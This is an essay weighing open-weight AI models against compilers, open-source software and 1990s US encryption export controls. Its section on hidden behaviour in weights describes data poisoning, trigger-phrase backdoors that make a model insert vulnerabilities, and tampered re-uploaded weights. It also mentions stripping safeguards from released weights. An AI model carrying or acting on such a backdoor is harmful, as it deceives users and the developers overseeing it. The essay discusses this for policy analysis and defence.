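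They allow some exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. Hacking is somewhere between the two examples. A request for a working exploit reveals more about its purpose than a request for an email, but security testers make the same request, and Hugging Face's investigators had theirs blocked.

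The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so. Rules on models place the work of compliance on a few developers, whereas rules on use spread it among everyone who builds or runs an application.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* suggests another way to divide the burden, based on experience with Drupal, an open-source program for running websites. A model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need human approval. Several of them may share responsibility for one incident because each had a different chance to prevent it. By this standard the makers of compilers bear very little, since they could have done almost nothing to prevent an attack.

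### What a compiler contributes to an attack

Malware authors use the same compilers as other programmers. Some pick less common languages because security products recognise the resulting files less reliably. Others use obfuscating compilers, which produce a program that does the same thing but is much harder to understand. Obfuscator-LLVM, an open-source project based on the same software as Clang, can replace simple arithmetic with convoluted equivalents, add branches that never run, and break up the order of a program. Companies use these techniques to stop rivals copying their code, and malware authors have adopted them to slow down investigators.

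Even an obfuscating compiler only disguises a program that somebody has already written. The attacker must first choose a target, find a weakness, work out how to exploit it, write the code and fix the mistakes. The compiler then takes seconds to run, and it is no use to somebody who cannot program.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone for a new compiler is almost empty. People who can write malware in C already have a compiler, and those who can't write it have no use for one. Counterfactual possession is also close to certain, because free compilers have been available worldwide for decades, and an attacker without one could write in a scripting language that needs no separate compiling step. Withholding a new compiler would therefore prevent practically no attacks.

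A language model can do much of the work that a compiler leaves to the attacker, as GLM-5.3 did when it built complete exploits. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* lists faster malware development among the threats that open release increases. Criminals were already trying this with much weaker models. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites WormGPT, a system built on the open model GPT-J that criminals used to write malware and convincing phishing emails. In the attack on the Argentine healthcare organisation, the attacker supplied little more than a target.

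Mensch was right that a model works at a higher level of abstraction than C, but that difference weakens his analogy. Each step up in abstraction moves some of the work from the user to the tool. C spared programmers the details of machine code, but they still had to work out the program themselves. When the user only has to state a goal, the tool also supplies the expertise, and most people used to be unable to attack anything because they lacked it.

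Mensch has since described models in terms that would not fit C. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest exploits. He added that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. He could still consistently prefer rules on how models are used, but he would need a reason other than the comparison with C.

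Anthropic's Claude model has written a C compiler, which a compiler specialist at the software company Modular called a milestone but not a revolution. The specialist was struck that Claude kept the design consistent across a large system, whereas earlier AI had written small snippets. A C compiler has no comparable ability, because it translates the program it receives and cannot decide what that program should be.

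Like developers who release model weights, the makers of a free compiler cannot see what people build with it or take back the copies. For compilers this has done little harm, because the copies add so little to anyone's ability to attack. Supporters of open weights can fairly conclude that the inability to recall a release is not enough reason to withhold it, though it does matter when the release turns out to have been a mistake.

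Compiled malware has shut down hospitals and factories, but hardly any of that damage depended on the attacker having a particular compiler. Even severe damage counts against a compiler only to the extent that the compiler contributed to it. An AI model that helped someone find the flaw and write the attack would have contributed more.

### The protections that compilers add

Compilers have probably helped defenders much more than attackers. Many vulnerabilities in C programs are memory errors. For example, a program might reserve space for a name of 100 characters, and an attacker might send 500. C does not check the length, so the extra characters can overwrite whatever is next to that space in memory. This may include the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who can replace that address can control what the computer does next.

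A compiler can make this harder by placing a secret random number, called a canary, between the reserved space and the return address. The program checks the number before it uses the address. If the number has changed, something has overwritten the memory, so the program stops. Compilers can also replace some unsafe copying operations with versions that check lengths, and build programs so that the operating system can load them at unpredictable places in memory. Many systems turn these protections on by default, so programmers who have never heard of them can add them by recompiling, and users receive them with the next update.

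Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors, whereas a patch removes only one flaw. Rust's compiler rejects programs that break its strict rules on memory use, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. It also adds checks on lengths that are known only when the program runs. Google has written much of Android's newer code in memory-safe languages and has reported that the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors has fallen sharply since 2019.

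The success of compiler protections is poor evidence that safeguards in open models will last. A stack canary protects the person running a program against outsiders, so that person wants to keep it. A malware author who compiles without one only makes the malware easier to break into. A model's safeguards, however, restrict the person running the model. Anyone who wants harmful answers has a reason to remove them and can do so once the weights are released, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also warns.

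Models can also help defenders by finding flaws in existing code. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos, a hosted model, to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. One would expect a new compiler to contribute less to defence.

### Why weights resemble a binary

Supporters of open weights also appeal to the success of open-source software in general. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, a submission to the US government from the Abundance Institute, cite a study of 1,607 code bases in 17 industries. It found open-source code in 96 per cent of them, and 77 per cent of all the lines were open source. They also cite an estimate that open-source software has created more than $8 trillion in value. They conclude that officials should start by presuming that open weights also have significant benefits compared with any risks.

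These figures show that open source is useful and that industries with demanding safety requirements rely on it, but not that publishing makes every digital file safer. Later in the same submission, while arguing that the US constitution protects publishing weights as speech, Chilson and Whitehair compare weights to object code, the machine-readable output of a compiler. This comparison is closer than the one with open-source software, and it makes their presumption harder to defend, because the benefits of inspection and repair come mainly from having the source code.

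Source code contains names for the parts of a program and often comments explaining why the programmer chose a particular method. A binary does the same work without most of that information. A specialist can analyse the binary, since the processor's manual defines what each instruction does, but the analysis is slow. Programmers normally repair a program by changing the source and compiling it again.

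Training produces weights in a loosely similar way. The developer's code processes a vast amount of text and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, describe the result as a lossy compression of the training data, so some of the information is permanently lost. They compare recovering it to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake. Weights are harder to interpret than a binary in one important respect, because no manual gives the meaning of each number.

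The missing data limits what a community can do together. Nobel et al. give the example of Intel and AMD, which both maintain the parts of the Linux kernel that support their chips. Their programmers propose changes, the project accepts them, and other users benefit. People can't contribute to an open-weight model with the same confidence, because they can't predict how a change will affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

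Open-weight models are also harder to take in a new direction than open-source software. Apple could build its Darwin operating system from earlier open-source projects because it had their source code. According to Nobel and his co-authors, even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2, the company's open-weight model, into the much better Llama 3. With only the weights, outsiders could adjust the model but not retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. They also have trouble diagnosing a model's behavior. If a model overuses the word "delve", they may suspect that the cause is formal Nigerian English in its training data, but without that data they can only guess.

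Licences restrict openness too. Llama 3.2's terms excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited a list of uses. Both restrictions conflict with the usual definition of open source. Meta could have fixed most of these problems by rewriting the licence, but that would not have supplied the missing data.

Some programmers object to comparing weights with compiled binaries, because developers work on weights directly. AI companies often improve an existing model by training its weights further, whereas hardly anyone maintains a large program by editing the binary. This difference makes weights much easier to adapt than a compiled program. A hospital, for example, can specialise a model without understanding the numbers in it. But weights are also harder to read than a binary, so the hospital has no simple way to learn what else the extra training changed, which is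 a security problem.

### Backdoors in compilers and build systems

Even when a program's source code is open, the program people run can differ from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a three-step attack could cause this in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use each version to build the next.

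1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source could spot the change.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler recognises its *own* source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once and then restores the original, clean source.

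From then on, the compiler's source contains nothing suspicious. But anyone who uses the infected binary to build a new compiler gets another infected binary, which again puts the secret password into the login program. Reading every line of source code would not reveal the attack. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

David A. Wheeler later developed a check called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler. The tester first uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, although its machine code will differ because a different compiler produced it. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect binary was built faithfully from its source code, the final file should match it bit for bit. A match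 rules out Thompson's trick unless the second compiler has the same backdoor, while a mismatch needs investigation.

The check needs the source code, an independent compiler and a build process that gives the same output every time. It proves only that the binary matches the source, so people still have to search the source for malicious code.

In 2015 attackers used a much simpler method against Apple's development software, Xcode. They put altered copies on file-sharing services in China, where downloads from Apple could be slow. Developers who used these copies unknowingly built malicious code, later named XcodeGhost, into their own apps. Some of these apps, including a version of the messaging service WeChat, passed Apple's review and reached the App Store. The developers' source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malicious code. Once people knew the cause, developers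 could rebuild their apps with a genuine copy of Xcode, and Apple could remove infected versions from its store.

In 2024, attackers came closer to a much larger success with XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools found on most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became one of the project's maintainers, and then released versions containing a backdoor. On some systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. A script that helped activate it was in the distributed packages but not in the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed part of the attack.

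Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published a warning in March 2024, before most widely used stable Linux versions had adopted the compromised release. Open development had let a stranger take partial control of an important program, but it also let Freund and others work out what had happened and the community go back to an earlier version. However, the delay, rather than the public code, prompted Freund's investigation, and he might never have looked if the backdoor had been faster.

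### Hidden behaviour in weights

A model can carry a backdoor too. In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to the model's training text. The model might then write sound code for almost everyone but add a vulnerability when a request contains a certain phrase. An attacker can also download an open-weight model, train the unwanted behaviour into it and upload the result under a trustworthy name. This second attack resembles XcodeGhost. Users can reduce the danger by checking that their file matches the original developer's, although this doesn't help if the original was poisoned.

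Wheeler's method has no ready equivalent for weights. Developers usually keep the training data private, and repeating a large training run rarely produces exactly the same weights. Even an exact repetition would not expose a backdoor planted in the data, because the second run would learn it too. In compiler terms, the malicious instruction is in the source, spread through more text than any group of people could read. Testers can try many prompts but not every possible trigger.

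People who hold the weights can also examine the numbers themselves, and AI has begun to help. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which game the network had learned to play. Without tools, Astra correctly identified it as Breakout, with 99 per cent confidence. They also asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model, better at mathematics without the usual training methods. Astra found a fault that made Qwen repeat its reasoning in loops, and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and its score on a test of following instructions tripled.

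The Qwen result weakens the claim that outsiders cannot repair a model without its training data. Nobel and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that users who found deep flaws might have to go back to the original developer. In the Qwen case, someone other than the developer found a fault in the published weights and corrected it with a small edit, which is much closer to ordinary software repair.

It is less clear how far the method extends. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the game network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input corresponded to a square on the game's grid. Three lines of code could map the squares the network relied on, and a person could recognise several of the games from that map. Qwen had a specific looping problem that its developer had already acknowledged. Goedecke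 thinks a skilled human researcher could have done all of this work.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the researchers for releasing complete logs but finds their eight experiments unequally supported, since some rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got one of the weight-reading examples to work with an open model on a laptop, so at least some of the ability to read weights is already widely available.

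Finding a backdoor is harder than finding the fault in Qwen. A looping model fails in ordinary use, so investigators know that something is wrong and can tell when they have fixed it. A competent attacker would make a poisoned model behave well until the trigger appeared. The most capable open models also have many millions of times more weights than the game network, and nobody has labelled their internal parts. AI may eventually make weights as easy to inspect as source code, but the game and Qwen results are too narrow to show that it already has.

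### Finding flaws and preventing misuse

The open-source analogy often combines two different tasks, fixing flaws and preventing misuse. If a compiler has a bug that makes some programs insecure, anyone who notices can report it, and other users benefit from the fix. But a criminal who compiles malware is using a compiler that works as intended, so having more people read GCC's source code would not make it any less useful for building malware.

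Nobel and his co-authors draw the same distinction for models. They accept that many outside testers can find security problems, biased answers and accidental harms, though less effectively than if they had the training data. They regard deliberate misuse as an even bigger danger, for which the comparison with open source is much less reassuring. They also note that the lack of training data may have an advantage, because it makes models harder to develop further for harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

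Some cases fall under both headings. Developers consider a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards a flaw, and outsiders are good at finding such prompts. But a person who wants the harmful answer from an open model will keep the version without the fix, whereas most users want patches for ordinary software flaws, even if many install them late.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea that a model could be made impossible to misuse, call monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models. Reviewing hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes the attack that followed, is easier for an analyst than judging a single request as it arrives. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor cautioned in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked.

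Withholding a model's weights differs from restricting a compiler because the developer can still host the model and sell access to it. A compiler takes little computing power to run and most programmers keep one on their own machine, so restricting it would deprive many people of an everyday tool. Withholding weights therefore deprives the public of less than the comparison suggests, though people who need the weights themselves lose more.

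Howard replies that access through a company's interface is much weaker than having the weights, which lets people fine-tune the model freely, study its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering) and change its internals. He feared that confining such access to a few companies and governments would give them dangerous power over everyone else. OpenAI did offer hosted fine-tuning, but Nobel and his co-authors note that it restricted the data customers could use and required them to put that data on its servers. Chilson and Whitehair write that their institute was building tools on an open Mistral model because it could run more experiments for the same money and did not want to rely on a company whose policies it might oppose.

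These are good reasons to value open weights. The part of the open-source precedent that applies best to AI models is outsiders' ability to test them and check a company's claims without its permission. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Private access for selected researchers could support some of the same work, but the developer could exclude its critics.

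More testing does not stop someone from misusing a model that works well, so defenders of openness also need an argument about availability. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes one by asking whether restricting access to a single provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Such a restriction would clearly not control compilers, because they are already widely available. Its effect on a new model depends on which other models attackers can obtain at the time and how capable those models are.

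*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel and his co-authors, argues against treating openness as a single decision. It divides an AI system into eight components, including computing power, training data, weights and the people who do the work, and each can be more or less open. A developer could, for example, publish data and test records that help outsiders find flaws while keeping the weights private, which is the reverse of the usual practice.

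Governments never came close to outlawing open-source software as such. The US Department of Defense did commission a study of the costs and benefits of banning it internally, but the study, published in 2003, advised against a ban. Officials were more willing to restrict particular kinds of code, notably strong encryption.

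## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only people with the right key can read it. Governments and armies long dominated the field, but in the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong methods, and by the early 1990s an ordinary office computer could run them. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the United States classed programs that keep information secret as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

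Opponents of restrictions on AI models often cite this episode. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, a post from an association of security and audit professionals, concludes that the years of effort to keep strong encryption inside American borders failed because nobody can control the export of mathematics. The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the controls in court, sees the same threat to free speech in attempts to restrict models. The controls did end, but while they lasted they had more effect than ISACA's post suggests, much of it harmful.

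### What companies could sell abroad

The fullest official study of the controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that included lawyers, computer scientists and members of the intelligence community. The committee identified two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because American intelligence agencies learn a great deal from intercepted foreign messages. The second was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to explain how a product worked if they wanted to export it.

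The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. A 40-bit key, which is a string of 40 ones and zeros, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits and it used one of two approved methods, RC2 or RC4. Such programs often use a second, slower method, called public-key encryption, to agree on the key before exchanging data, and the limit for public keys was 512 bits. The two limits are not comparable, because an attacker doesn't have to try every public key. With RSA, the best-known public-key method, the attacker has to find the two prime numbers whose product is the 512-bit number in the public key.

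The committee could find no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Keys of that length were already too short to keep a message secure. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key and recovered the text in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but it would have needed more than 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used by DES, the American government's encryption standard at the time.

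Banks, however, could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign branches of American firms usually received licences for products stronger than 40 bits. Products that only checked a user's identity, without concealing data, were not on the munitions list.

### PGP and the two court cases

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon appeared on the internet and abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules exempted printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it, apparently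 without breaking any American rule.

Two professors challenged the controls in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, his instructions in English and even his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court.

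On appeal, two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Bernstein (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before speech. American courts allow such rules only with strict safeguards, and the judges found almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for a decision once they referred an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

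The judges called their holding narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they expressed no opinion on compiled object code. They also noted that the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people want to use such code and very few want to read it.

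Less than five months after the decision, in September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the court sent the case back without a new ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district judge who had earlier ruled for him decided that he had no standing to sue.

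The second challenge came from Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption code on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. He lost in the district court, which held that the code's function outweighed its expressive side. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

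Even with this protection, Junger might not be free to publish. The Sixth Circuit said courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them directly and materially, and national security could still outweigh free speech. The judges found that the evidence before them did not settle which should prevail, and returned the case to the lower court to consider under the new export rules.

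One appeals court held that source code is protected speech, and its ruling stands. But no surviving appeals court decision held that the encryption controls were unconstitutional, so the popular summary that the courts established that "code is speech" is only partly right. Neither appeals court ruled on object code, which leaves open what the cases would mean for model weights.

### How the controls ended

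The government relaxed its export controls in stages. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civil and military uses. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a system in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as an attempt to influence the domestic market as well. Congress had set no limit on encryption inside the United States, but most companies did not want to make separate domestic and foreign versions, so the export rules affected what Americans could buy.

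Key recovery was never widely adopted, and 56-bit keys soon looked weak too. In July 1998 EFF showed a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a DES key in 56 hours. That year the government freed 56-bit products from most export restrictions and allowed exports of stronger products to more industries, including insurance and medicine.

The decisive change came in January 2000, when companies were allowed to sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a review or a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Later that year officials extended this exemption to programs compiled from such code. Since 2021 most publishers of standard encryption have not had to send this notice.

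Under the notification rule, the government learned what people had published but no longer decided whether they could publish it. This removed nearly all the burden on open-source programmers.

### Whether the controls contained anything

In 1996, the National Research Council thought both sides of the argument were partly right. Its committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world by more than a trivial amount. More than half the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and foreign buyers trusted American software. They mostly wanted integrated products, such as a browser or word processor with encryption built in, and very few foreign companies made those. A study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. When American companies left strong encryption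 out of their exports, hardly anyone else supplied it in a form that ordinary users would notice.

The best argument for the controls is that they worked through the default settings of popular products. A spy or a careful criminal could download a separate encryption program, but most people kept the defaults, so their messages stayed readable. The committee also accepted that the controls could not affect major foreign powers, which designed their own encryption.

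Few people abroad used encryption in 1996, but few Americans did either, although no law stopped them. The committee thought the low use abroad probably came from both the export controls and a general lack of interest in security, but it could not tell how much came from each.

Critics of the controls relied on counts of foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, which had kept a list since 1993, had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. But it had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected. When the committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found serious mistakes. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. A magazine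 reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated an earlier list of encryption products made outside the United States. The researchers posted requests for information to mailing lists and newsgroups, searched the web and read trade magazines. They found 805 products, 149 more than in December 1997, from 35 countries. At least 167 used encryption methods with longer keys than DES, and the researchers judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

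Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These ties are a reason for caution about the survey's assessment of quality, but less so about its list of products, which anyone could check. Even if the survey is accurate, only about a fifth of the products were clearly stronger than DES, and it did not measure how many people used them.

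Some of the foreign companies sold products that made up for the weak encryption in exported American browsers. Brokat, a German internet banking software firm founded in 1994, entered the market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in those browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that routed traffic from a 40-bit American browser through its own 128-bit program. The export restrictions had created an opportunity for these companies in a market where the National Research Council had found almost no sellers two or three years earlier.

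The later survey, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar's *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), counted 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. This does not show that foreign production had shrunk since 1999, because few products appeared in both surveys and neither search was exhaustive. According to Schneier on Security's *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries* (2016), 44 per cent of the foreign products were free and 34 per cent open source. The survey was part of a newer dispute over whether the United States should force companies to build in police access, and it is good evidence that determined users would have had foreign alternatives. Little can be inferred from it about the 1990s, since the controls had ended sixteen years before.

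*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* also says the 1999 researchers had shown that the export rules did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, but that goes further than their evidence. A count of existing products doesn't show how many there would have been without the rules, or how many more people would have used encryption if Netscape and Microsoft had shipped the strong kind everywhere in 1995. The two surveys and the National Research Council largely measured different things. Anyone abroad who looked for strong encryption could get it throughout the decade, but for several years the controls kept it from everyone else there.

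### The cost to ordinary users

Most users of the encryption weakened by export controls were businesses and private individuals rather than intelligence targets, and many were in the United States. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops but offered a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could reach the download site. Far more Americans used the weak version because downloading was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. US customers could replace it, but the National Research Council expected many not to. The FBI, which favoured the controls, told the council's committee that they "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold in the United States.

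The export controls also affected products that nobody had meant to restrict. Kerberos checks the identity of people who log in to a network, a purpose the rules allowed. But it also included a little code for keeping data secret, so most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that checked identities. One company dropped every security feature that used encryption from a product because it feared the licensing process. In China, intruders copied files from an office that provided customer support for a multinational company. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the office belonged to a Chinese company, so the usual exception for American-controlled firms didn't clearly apply.

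Unpredictable licensing made the export controls more burdensome. Officials did not always explain why they had refused a licence, sometimes because the reasons were secret. One company was still waiting after a year for a licence that its government contacts had called a formality. Small firms, which lacked the lawyers that large firms had for such problems, had a good reason to leave encryption out of their products.

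### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm from the controls came 15 years after they had ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s the list had to include "export" methods, with 512-bit public keys, so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but they remained in widely used software, and many administrators never switched them off.

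In March 2015 researchers, several of them at INRIA, announced an attack they called FREAK. The attacker must be able to alter the victim's connection, for example by running the wireless network in a café.

1. The victim's browser asks the server for a strong method. The attacker changes the request on its way, so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
2. A server that still supports the old method replies with a 512-bit public key, which it signs to prove that the key is genuine.
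3. The browser never asked for a weak key and ought to refuse it. Because of a bug, several popular browsers accepted it, including Apple's Safari.
4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which in 2015 took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until somebody restarted them, so an attacker could do this work in advance.
5. With the factors, the attacker can work out the secret that protects the connection, read or change everything that passes, and forge the final message that would have revealed the tampering.

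Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 per cent of the secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA. Among the million most popular websites, the share was 9.6 per cent.

Logjam, which another group published in May 2015, attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange and did not depend on a bug in the browser. Diffie-Hellman is a different way of agreeing on a key, in which both sides calculate with a large prime number that need not be secret. The attacker again changes the browser's request to ask for the export version, and the server replies with a 512-bit prime. The server signs this reply, but the signature doesn't cover the name of the chosen method, so the attacker can relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The browser then treats it as a normal reply with a small prime.

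Breaking Diffie-Hellman takes a long calculation for each prime, then a short one for each connection. The researchers took a week to do the long calculation and about a minute to do each short one. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4 per cent supported the export version, and 82 per cent of those used the same prime. A week's calculation on that prime would therefore have exposed connections to about 7 per cent of the top million sites.

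Software makers fixed the browsers quickly, and nobody has shown that criminals used either attack on a large scale. The people who left obsolete methods switched on for 15 years are partly to blame. But the 512-bit keys existed because of the export rules, and the keys endangered Americans as well as foreigners. Repealing the rules did not remove the weak encryption they had left in other people's software, and the government had no way to remove it.

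### Criminal use of strong encryption

Officials had warned that criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption to conceal their activities. In 1997 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had supported government access to keys, and William Baugh, a former senior FBI official, collected cases from investigators. They estimated that encryption had appeared in at least 500 criminal cases worldwide and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 per cent a year. Yet in most of the investigations they heard about, encryption had not stopped the police. Officers persuaded a suspect to give up the key, found it written down, guessed a password or relied on other evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had encrypted some of its records, but the Japanese authorities found the key on a disk.

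Encryption blocked more police wiretaps as it became a default setting. The US courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps and began to collect data on encryption in 2001. Officers first reported in 2012 that encryption had kept them from reading what they intercepted, and that year it happened in four wiretaps. In 2017 state officers encountered encryption in 102 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 97 of them. Federal officers encountered it in 57 and could not read the messages in 37. Judges authorised 3,813 wiretaps that year, so encryption defeated roughly one in 28. The true effect on investigations was probably greater, since police have little reason to apply for a wiretap that they expect to fail.

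Claims by officials need checking as well. In 2017 and early 2018 the FBI said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year, despite having legal authority to do so. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the bureau had counted many devices more than once because it used three separate databases. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still large, but the main statistic in a national debate had been roughly four to eight times too high.

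Police have also found ways around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, a service that sold encrypted phones largely to criminals, and read users' messages for months. Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests. The episode shows how much organised criminals had come to depend on encryption, and that losing one source of evidence can push investigators towards another.

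Ransomware is a different kind of misuse, because the attacker encrypts somebody else's files. The program encrypts the files with a new key, then encrypts that key with the attacker's public key. Only the attacker's private key, which is never on the victim's computer, can reverse this. If the attacker has made no mistakes, the victim has to restore the files from a backup, pay, or lose them. The researchers Adam Young and Moti Yung described the scheme in 1996, when the export controls were still in force. Criminals first made large sums from it after 2013, once bitcoin had given them a convenient way to collect payment. The analysis company Chainalysis put ransom payments at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. These figures exclude the much larger cost of cancelled operations and lost work. Hospitals have been frequent victims.

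Stricter export controls would hardly have prevented ransomware. The RSA algorithm has been public since the 1970s, many ransomware gangs work from Russia, and criminals would have ignored the 40-bit limit on exported encryption. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, which requires no encryption.

### What strong encryption protects

The same methods protect online banking, medical records, software updates and nearly all web traffic. Most of this benefit goes unmeasured because nobody can count the thefts that encryption prevented. The best-known attempt to estimate part of it in money is a 2018 study of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, commissioned. AES replaced DES in 2001. Two Belgian cryptographers designed it and won an open international competition organised by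 NIST.

The study put the benefit of AES to the American economy at $250 billion or more between 1996 and 2017. It asked organisations that make or use encryption what they would have had to spend if NIST had not created the standard, for example on developing and testing alternatives. It then extrapolated their answers to similar organisations across the economy. The benefits to respondents alone were 29 times the cost of the programme. For the whole economy they were 1,976 times the cost, so almost all of the $250 billion comes from extrapolation. The respondents' estimates of what they would have spent without AES are also uncertain, and some respondents sold products that use it.

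The figure compares AES with a world in which companies had to manage without this common standard. It does not estimate what society would have lost if strong encryption had stayed under export control, which could be far more, and it does not subtract the harm done by criminals who use encryption. It does support the modest conclusion that one freely published method saved a great deal of duplicated work.

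Governments have come to value that protection too. In 2024 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into its telephone companies and could intercept some calls and messages. That December, American cybersecurity officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging apps.

### How far the case carries over to weights

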